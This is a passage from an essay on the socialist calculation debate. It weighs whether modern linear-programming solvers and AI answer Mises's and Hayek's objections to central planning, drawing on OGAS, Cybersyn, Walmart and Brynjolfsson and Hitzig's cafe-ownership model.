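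Shalizi was right about the difference, but he overestimated how long the harder problem would stay out of reach. The methods behind his formula rearrange the whole table into a form that takes far more memory, and they are hard to spread over many processors. *Scaling up linear programming with PDLP* (Lu and Applegate, 2024) describes a Google solver that avoids these problems. It repeatedly multiplies by the original table, so it benefits from empty entries as Cockshott and Cottrell's method does, but it also chooses between alternatives. Google has used it since May 2023 to route traffic in its data centres.

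Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) took the same approach further in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*. They used 76 graphics processors to solve a problem with 13.6 billion variables in 32 minutes. Shalizi had predicted that a problem with fewer variables would take a thousand years, and he thought closing the gap would take another half-century of faster chips.

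However, their problem was easier than a national plan would be. It was an artificial problem about sending many goods through a shared network, with only 2 million constraints, while a plan for 12 million goods in a thousand places would need roughly one for each good in each place. The same software failed on a standard test problem with 32 million variables, less than a four-hundredth as many as theirs. The number of variables is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and nobody knows how hard a real plan would be to solve, because nobody has compiled one in such detail. Still, the number of variables alone is no longer a good reason to dismiss planning.

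Some critics also based their estimates on needlessly slow methods. In 2013 the economist Lucas Engelhardt calculated that dividing 80,000 goods among six billion people to maximise their total satisfaction would take 10¹⁹ years. In *Critique of Engelhardt on planning* (2021), Cottrell wrote a program that solved this problem for 10,000 people and 10,000 goods in about a minute on a desktop computer, and estimated that a supercomputer could solve the full problem in about five minutes.

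Fixed costs remain hard to plan for. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs much the same whether it is full or nearly empty, so planners have to decide whether to run it at all. Linear programs assume that costs rise smoothly with output, and no general method quickly solves large problems with many such yes-or-no decisions. Shalizi acknowledged that fixed costs also cause problems in markets, where they tend to produce monopolies.

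### What to maximise

Every linear program needs a way to score outcomes, so somebody has to decide, for example, how many towels are worth one nappy. Leonid Kantorovich, the Soviet mathematician who invented the method, assumed that planners had already fixed the proportions of all the goods and wanted to produce as much as possible in those proportions. Shalizi objected that choosing the proportions raises the same problem. No one has real preferences over 12 million goods in a thousand places. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also involve choices about who gets what.

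A program of Cockshott's shows how easily planners can choose the wrong formula to maximize. It gives each good a "harmony" score and shifts resources between industries to raise the total. Cockshott and Cottrell wanted shortages to count for more than surpluses, but in the formula they print as an illustration, a good that falls short of its target by a fraction u scores −u², and one that exceeds it by u scores √u. A 10 per cent shortage therefore lowers the total by 0.01, while a 10 per cent surplus raises it by 0.32. An economy with 10 per cent too little bread and 10 per cent too many teapots would score higher than one that met both targets exactly. The formula is easy to correct, but until someone does, the program will shift resources to raise the wrong score.

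Cockshott and Cottrell's better answer is a consumer market, where shoppers compare towels and nappies for themselves and the planners only have to respond. This is a good answer for anything sold in a shop, but it doesn't settle how much to invest or how clean a river should be. They leave those questions to political decisions, as market economies partly do. The computer would also replace only half of the market. Shalizi, answering another critic, said he could not see how exchanging tokens for goods differed from a market.

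### Planning inside Walmart and Amazon

Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski, in *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), base their argument on existing companies instead of algorithms. At Walmart and Amazon, managers and software decide where millions of products go, without an auction between the company's own warehouses. Phillips and Rozworski conclude that much of the Western economy is already centrally planned. In a magazine article that Econlib quotes, they write that such planning "is not just feasible, but works incredibly well".

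The economist Herbert Simon made a related point in 1991, which Shalizi quotes with approval. Simon imagined a visitor from Mars whose telescope showed organisations as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of the picture would be green in both the United States and the Soviet Union, because most people work inside organisations that run on instructions.

But Walmart plans with prices it did not have to work out. It knows what suppliers charge for toothpaste, what drivers earn and what rivals charge, so it can tell whether selling toothpaste makes money. Shalizi argued that profit makes planning possible inside a firm by giving it a clear and narrow goal, although he later agreed that other clear goals could exist. A planner of the whole economy would have no outside prices to use. Cockshott and Cottrell themselves say that a capitalist firm's costs presuppose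 markets for its inputs, which is why they needed labour values.

So the Walmart argument is strong against the claim that no organisation could track millions of goods, but weak against Mises's argument. Its supporters know that taking over the companies would not be enough. Phillips and Rozworski have a chapter called "Nationalization Is Not Enough", and a Baffler essay defending planning says that nobody can "just seize Amazon or Walmart, socialize it, and call it a day".

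### OGAS as a path not taken

Present-day supporters of planning cite OGAS as a missed opportunity, arguing that officials stopped it for political reasons before anyone could find out whether the mathematics worked. Глушкова and colleagues, and also Pikhorovich, are sympathetic to Glushkov and describe his principles and planning methods in enough detail for someone to try them again.

The political obstacles are well documented, but the mathematics was also an obstacle at the time. Glushkov's planning program handled 1,200 items, one ten-thousandth of Nove's count. Cockshott and Cottrell argue that when Soviet leaders were interested in planning by computer, Soviet machines could handle only coarse tables. By the mid-1980s, they say, Western equipment was good enough, but the economists around Gorbachev wanted markets. They add that their own system would need free access to computers and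 information, which Brezhnev's government would never have allowed.

Third Bit's *Big Tech is Soviet* (2026) restates Phillips and Rozworski's argument that the Soviet collapse showed only that the country lacked the computing power to coordinate a complex economy, and draws a comparison with Amazon, which can locate nearly every item in its warehouses in real time. This argument is hard to reconcile with the view that politics blocked OGAS. If Soviet planning failed for lack of computing power, OGAS would not have worked in 1970 even with the Politburo's support, while Amazon's computers would not have saved Soviet planning if the ministries caused its failure.

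The other precedent supporters cite is Cybersyn, which the British management theorist Stafford Beer designed for Salvador Allende's government in Chile. By 1973 it used telex and microwave links to give ministers industrial figures no more than a day old. The government used the network to keep goods moving during a boycott by lorry companies, and the project ended with Pinochet's coup.

Since then, the argument has moved from computers in general to data and AI. Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, has said that big data will let people "finally achieve a planned economy". Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) pairs this with a reply from the economists Peter Boettke and Rosolino Candela, who see it as little more than Lange's proposal of the 1930s. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute takes the other side, arguing that markets, considered as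 information technology, "are unlikely to have the upper hand" this time. Evgeny Morozov, who made a podcast about Allende's Chile, is warier. In The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI*, he lists plugging AI companies' models "into a planning apparatus" among socialists' familiar reflexes.

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, tried to compare planning and markets in simulated economies with 150 industries. The planner lost about 0.10 points of welfare on average and the market about 0.31. But Fernández Salguero warns that the design favoured the planner, so the result is more a test of the software than of planning. Only the planner used the table of which goods are needed to make which others. In a typical simulated economy, about 41 per cent of the industries had no firm, and none could enter.

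Some supporters of planning now think the argument about computing power is over and a harder one remains. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which proposes a way to plan without market prices, notes that even opponents accept that computation should not be the problem. But it calls the objection that a planner would not know what to compute "still very valid".

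## Whether AI answers Hayek's objection

Writers on both sides often conflate the arguments of Mises and Hayek. In 1990 the socialist economist Robert Heilbroner conceded in *The New Yorker* that Mises had been right, but the argument he credited to Mises, that no planning board could gather enough information, is closer to Hayek's. In 2020 Duncan Foley took Mises to mean that nobody could calculate millions of prices, and pointed out that Alan Turing and others had prepared the way for machines that could. Boettke, Candela and Truitt recount both episodes in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*. The differences matter because AI could help much more with some objections than with others.

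### Prices for capital goods

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, Mises (1920) accepted that a socialist state could have money and a market for consumer goods. If the state gave out coupons for cigars and cigarettes, people would trade them, and the rate of exchange would show what they preferred. But the state would own all the machines, land and raw materials and would never sell them, so they would have no prices.

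Mises gave the example of a new railway, which would make some goods cheaper to transport but would take iron, coal, machinery and labour to build. Planners could list the tonnes and hours on each side, but they could not subtract tonnes of iron from hours of work without a common unit. Money prices supply that unit, and they also reflect what other buyers would have done with the iron. Mises did not think it would help to let a state coal syndicate sell to a state iron syndicate, because he believed a price meant something only if each side owned what it traded.

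He made two exceptions. The head of a small household can see all its work and so needs no prices. An economy in which nothing ever changed could keep using the arrangements it inherited from a market.

Mises also conceded that planners might find the value of a machine by working out what would go unsatisfied if they withdrew it. He thought they could not reduce such values to a single unit, but shadow prices do almost exactly this, with the planners' chosen goal as the unit. Planners who have agreed on a goal and have accurate data can therefore use a computer to answer much of what Mises wrote in 1920, but Hayek's argument was about the data.

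### Knowledge of time and place

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek accepted that for someone who knew all the available resources and everyone's preferences, the problem of finding the best plan would be "purely one of logic", but he argued that nobody knows all this. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had claimed that consumers, by valuing goods, automatically value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that this follows only for a single mind that also knows the supply of every input. The same reply applies to *Max*, a thought experiment about an AI planner with unlimited computing power, because computing power does not supply those facts.

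Many of the facts Hayek had in mind are useful only briefly. One person knows a machine is idle, and a shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty. Prices let people respond to such facts without learning them. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price rises and other users use less, without needing to know which of the two happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads to people who have never heard of the mine.

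Hayek added that a central planner would have to rely on statistics, which lump together things that differ in place and quality. Gosplan's material balances did rely on such statistics, but a planner today would need them much less. A large retailer records every sale in every shop, and a computer can use the records without adding them up first. Glushkov designed OGAS partly to avoid adding up figures repeatedly between the factory and Moscow. Faster data also weaken Hayek's point that circumstances change before a planner hears of them.

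Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but cannot fully put into words or data, is harder to collect. Until recently programmers had to write down the rules a computer followed, so computers could not be given a skill that nobody could explain. Machine-learning systems can learn some of these skills from examples. Better AI could therefore overcome a good part of Hayek's 1945 argument, wherever people's actions reveal what they know. But actions do not reveal all knowledge in advance. Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, imagines a woman, Sarah, who needs a car to get to work. To find the best arrangement for her, the planner would have to know that the local mechanic is her uncle and would give her a discount if she asked.

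### Competition as discovery

Sarah's uncle at least knows that he would give the discount, but in a 1968 lecture, which Marcellus Snow translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), Hayek turned to facts that nobody knows yet. He said that competition in business, like a race, is useful because nobody knows the result in advance. It shows what people want, how scarce those things are and who can make them most cheaply. For example, neither the cook nor the customers know whether a town will support a Georgian restaurant until somebody opens one. People also learn what their skills are good for when someone offers to pay for them, so they could not have listed these skills for a government agency beforehand.

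Hayek described the market's adjustments as negative feedback, the central idea of cybernetics. A seller who expected customers and got none changes the price or the product. Glushkov also wanted the economy to correct itself by feedback, but with the signals passing through a network of computers.

Hayek admitted that a market produces less than a computer could with all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire, but he thought it fairer to compare markets with other methods that people could actually use. He also accepted that nobody can measure how well competition discovers things, because that would require knowing what there was to discover. This makes his argument hard to test, but it does not rule out comparing markets with an AI planner.

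Such a planner could experiment too. It could open three restaurants and keep the one that people liked, and AI would make it easier to come up with ideas and predict which would fail. But the planner would be less likely than a market to try an idea it had wrongly judged to be bad, because in a market one investor who disagrees is enough to fund it. The state could give budgets to rival teams, but the more freedom it gave them, the more the system would resemble a market. Better AI could greatly improve discovery by a central planner, but that wouldn't prove that central planning discovers more than many people trying things independently.

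### Reasons to misreport

A planner also depends on people who may gain by misreporting. Suppose a factory can make 100 tonnes a month. If its director reports a capacity of 80, he gets an easy target, delivers 85 and collects a bonus. If he reports 100, he loses the bonus if there is a single breakdown. Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy's Institute of Economics, wrote in his 1990 foreword to the essay by Mises that the state set a Soviet enterprise's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so an enterprise that spent more was allowed more profit.

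Supporters of planning recognise the problem. Cockshott and Cottrell write of the need for incentives "so that it will be in people's interest to supply accurate information", as quoted by Boettke and Candela in a passage reprinted in P2P Foundation's *Problem with Technosocialism*.

AI could help by comparing a factory's reported output with its electricity use and its customers' records. This would catch many lies about what the factory did, but it would be worse at catching lies about what the factory could have done. The director could also use AI to make a false report consistent. Economists have designed rules under which people do best by telling the truth, but the planner usually has to give the better-informed person something extra. Private companies have the same trouble with their divisions, but a company whose head office believes too many false reports loses money to competitors.

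### A model of when the centre should own

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most careful argument that AI changes the balance between central and local control. The paper is about who should own a business's assets once AI can move local knowledge to the centre and process more of it there, and it does not propose socialism.

One of their examples is a chain of cafes. Each manager decides how much effort to put into learning the neighbourhood's tastes. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so the manager's reward depends on bargaining afterwards, and a manager who owns the cafe can bargain harder. The model has four main quantities:

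- N is the number of managers, each with one cafe.
- K is the number of cafes that headquarters can process at once, up to N.
- λ is the coordination gain. If λ is 1.5, a manager's extra effort is worth 50 per cent more when headquarters runs the cafes together.
- α is local autonomy, the share of the value of that effort, without any coordination gain, that a manager could still produce alone. It runs from 0 to 1.

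The example has two cafes and a headquarters that can process information from both. The parties divide the surplus by the Shapley value, which gives each of them their average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. One part of the manager's reward is the same whoever owns the cafe. The rest is proportional to λ/6 if headquarters owns it, and to 1/6 + α/2 if the manager does. The α/2 term arises because a manager who owns the cafe can leave and keep it. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is better if λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

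Suppose that a cafe is worthless without its manager's local knowledge and that the manager cannot pass it on. When headquarters bargains with one manager, the other cafe is no use to it, so the coordination gain disappears from that part of the reward. The comparison becomes 1/6 against 1/6 + α/2, and local ownership does better. This equation expresses Hayek's argument. If AI can turn the knowledge into data, headquarters can own it along with the cafe, and the first result holds again.

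With N similar cafes and limited processing capacity, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafes and an α of 0.2, the condition requires λ to exceed about 6.2 if headquarters can process only two cafes, but only 1.24 if AI lets it process all ten. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership may be better even when λ is lower.

The fall from 6.2 is so large partly because the equations include a severe assumption. If headquarters cannot process a cafe, its manager loses the whole reward from working with headquarters, not just the coordination gain. If such cafes carried on uncoordinated instead, the threshold would be 1 + (N/K) × α(N + 1)/(N − 1), and it would fall from about 2.2 to 1.24. More processing capacity would still favour the centre, but by much less.

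The model also takes the value of output as given. A real cafe chain, like Walmart, can rely on market prices for this, so Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answer Hayek's 1945 argument, not Mises's. Nobody in the model invents a new kind of cafe, and the managers' knowledge reaches headquarters accurately and at no cost. Yet Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that centralisation can reduce people's bargaining power, which would give a manager a good reason to withhold some knowledge from the system.

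### The evidence from shops

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take much of their evidence from American retailing. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies installed a system that told each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said, "The manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began connecting its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and managers at headquarters decided what each shop would stock.

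Over the same decades, the share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. The share of the four largest retailers rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

These figures fit the model, but most of the change came before modern AI, and large chains have other advantages, such as buying in bulk. The one trial they cite of an AI running a shop itself, by Anthropic in 2025, made no profit, though AI models have improved a great deal since. The evidence also supports Hayek's later argument in one respect. Nobody could be sure in 1980 that shops run from headquarters would do better. Retailers found out by competing for customers, who could go elsewhere if Mrs. Fields got it wrong.

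### Why decisions might stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that could keep decisions away from the centre. In 2025 they thought people were still better at handling objects, reading faces and dealing with rare cases with little data. Their example was a toddler who can recognise an elephant after seeing a couple of pictures, while AI systems typically needed many. That example is now dated, because current models can often work from one or two pictures, although they have first trained on a vast number of others.

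Even if AI made every decision, distance would sometimes make central control impractical. A rover on Mars, for example, cannot wait for instructions from Earth. Separate AIs might also need their own authority to deal with events that no contract covered. As a counterpoint, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cited studies in which a single AI outperformed a team of AIs. Those studies are weaker evidence for centralisation now that AI agents work productively in large teams, though a team can still have one owner. Competition and privacy laws can also limit centralisation, and people may want a human judge or doctor.

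The economist Daron Acemoglu is more worried about who would control central planning. In a 2023 article for Project Syndicate, he described the idea that AI might make planning more efficient than markets as a superficial criticism of Hayek. He argued that an AI would still have trouble with knowledge that never enters statistics, and that a planner with good information could use it to do harm. His example is the Ukrainian famine of the early 1930s, when by his account Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible.

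Acemoglu thought AI raised a deeper problem for Hayek inside market economies. A few companies were building the leading models, and much of humanity might end up getting its information from the same one. Hayek had relied on markets to keep knowledge and decisions dispersed, but markets might no longer do this. Acemoglu still wanted decentralisation, but he thought it might now require regulation, which Hayek's followers usually oppose. Better AI would not remove the objection to centralised control and could make it more pressing, because a more capable planner can also do more damage.

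### The replies from Hayek's side

Boettke and Candela argue in *On the feasibility of technosocialism* (2023) that no advance in computing can replace discovery through competition. They reason that people learn what things are worth in a particular setting by exchanging them, and that a computer can only process the data those exchanges produce. The economist Lynne Kiesling develops this argument in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. In her view, data are an incomplete substitute for knowledge, which also involves perception and judgement, and an AI cannot weigh one use of a resource against another until people tell it what they care about.

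Better AI could improve the judgement, but it could not produce records of exchanges that never took place. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, answer that this does not settle the question, because planning with new technology might discover the same things in another way. They are right that describing how markets discover things does not prove that nothing else can, but it is up to supporters of planning to build something that does.

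Martinelli tries to show that planning is impossible no matter what AI can do. He distinguishes three levels of agency. An active agent, such as a thermostat, responds to its surroundings. A reactive agent chooses how to reach a goal it has been given, and a proactive agent can set new goals for itself. He argues that markets need proactive entrepreneurs and that neither an AI nor a government agency can replace them.

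The argument depends on what counts as a new goal. AI agents already set themselves intermediate goals, and an entrepreneur who opens a bakery to make money is arguably doing the same. If such goals count, better AI could defeat the argument. If they don't count because people trained the AI, the argument survives but no longer shows that an AI would run the bakery badly. Martinelli also holds planning to a very high standard, requiring that each of a thousand people receive the exact car they would have chosen in a free market. Hayek's standard, which compares planning with other available methods, is fairer.

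*The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a 2026 preprint, concerns the data that AI models learn from. Today's models train on records of market economies, including prices that people reached by bidding against each other. If planning replaced markets, the old prices would go out of date, and there would be no new ones to show what each resource would have been worth in its next-best use. The preprint also analyses 127 AI companies and finds that dependence on a model provider helps predict whether a company survives, but this has little bearing on whether a state could plan.

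A more capable model trained on the same records would not solve this problem, but a planner could collect new bids. The shops in Cockshott and Cottrell's proposal would supply bids for consumer goods, and AI agents could bid for steel on behalf of factories. The agents' bids would be only as accurate as the factories' reports of what they could do with the steel.

Some followers of Mises think this focus on knowledge is a mistake. The *Financial Times* had suggested that an AI with access to everyone's transactions "would surely bury Hayek". In a 2026 post, which the Property and Freedom Society republished, the economist Saifedean Ammous replied that the real obstacle is the lack of property rights. He argued that a computer, however much information it has, cannot calculate profit and loss on capital that nobody owns, because nobody gains from a good decision or loses from a bad one. He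 thought this explained why Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people while socialism failed in tiny Estonia. Estonia is a poor example, because it was part of the Soviet Union and Moscow did much of its planning.

A different kind of decision-maker might answer part of Ammous's argument, though more data would not. A minister may take less care with a factory because he doesn't own it. A well-trained AI planner would not need to own the factory to take care with it. But ownership also means that people who keep making bad investments run out of capital and others take over. A state with a single planner would have no other planner to take over if that one kept investing badly.
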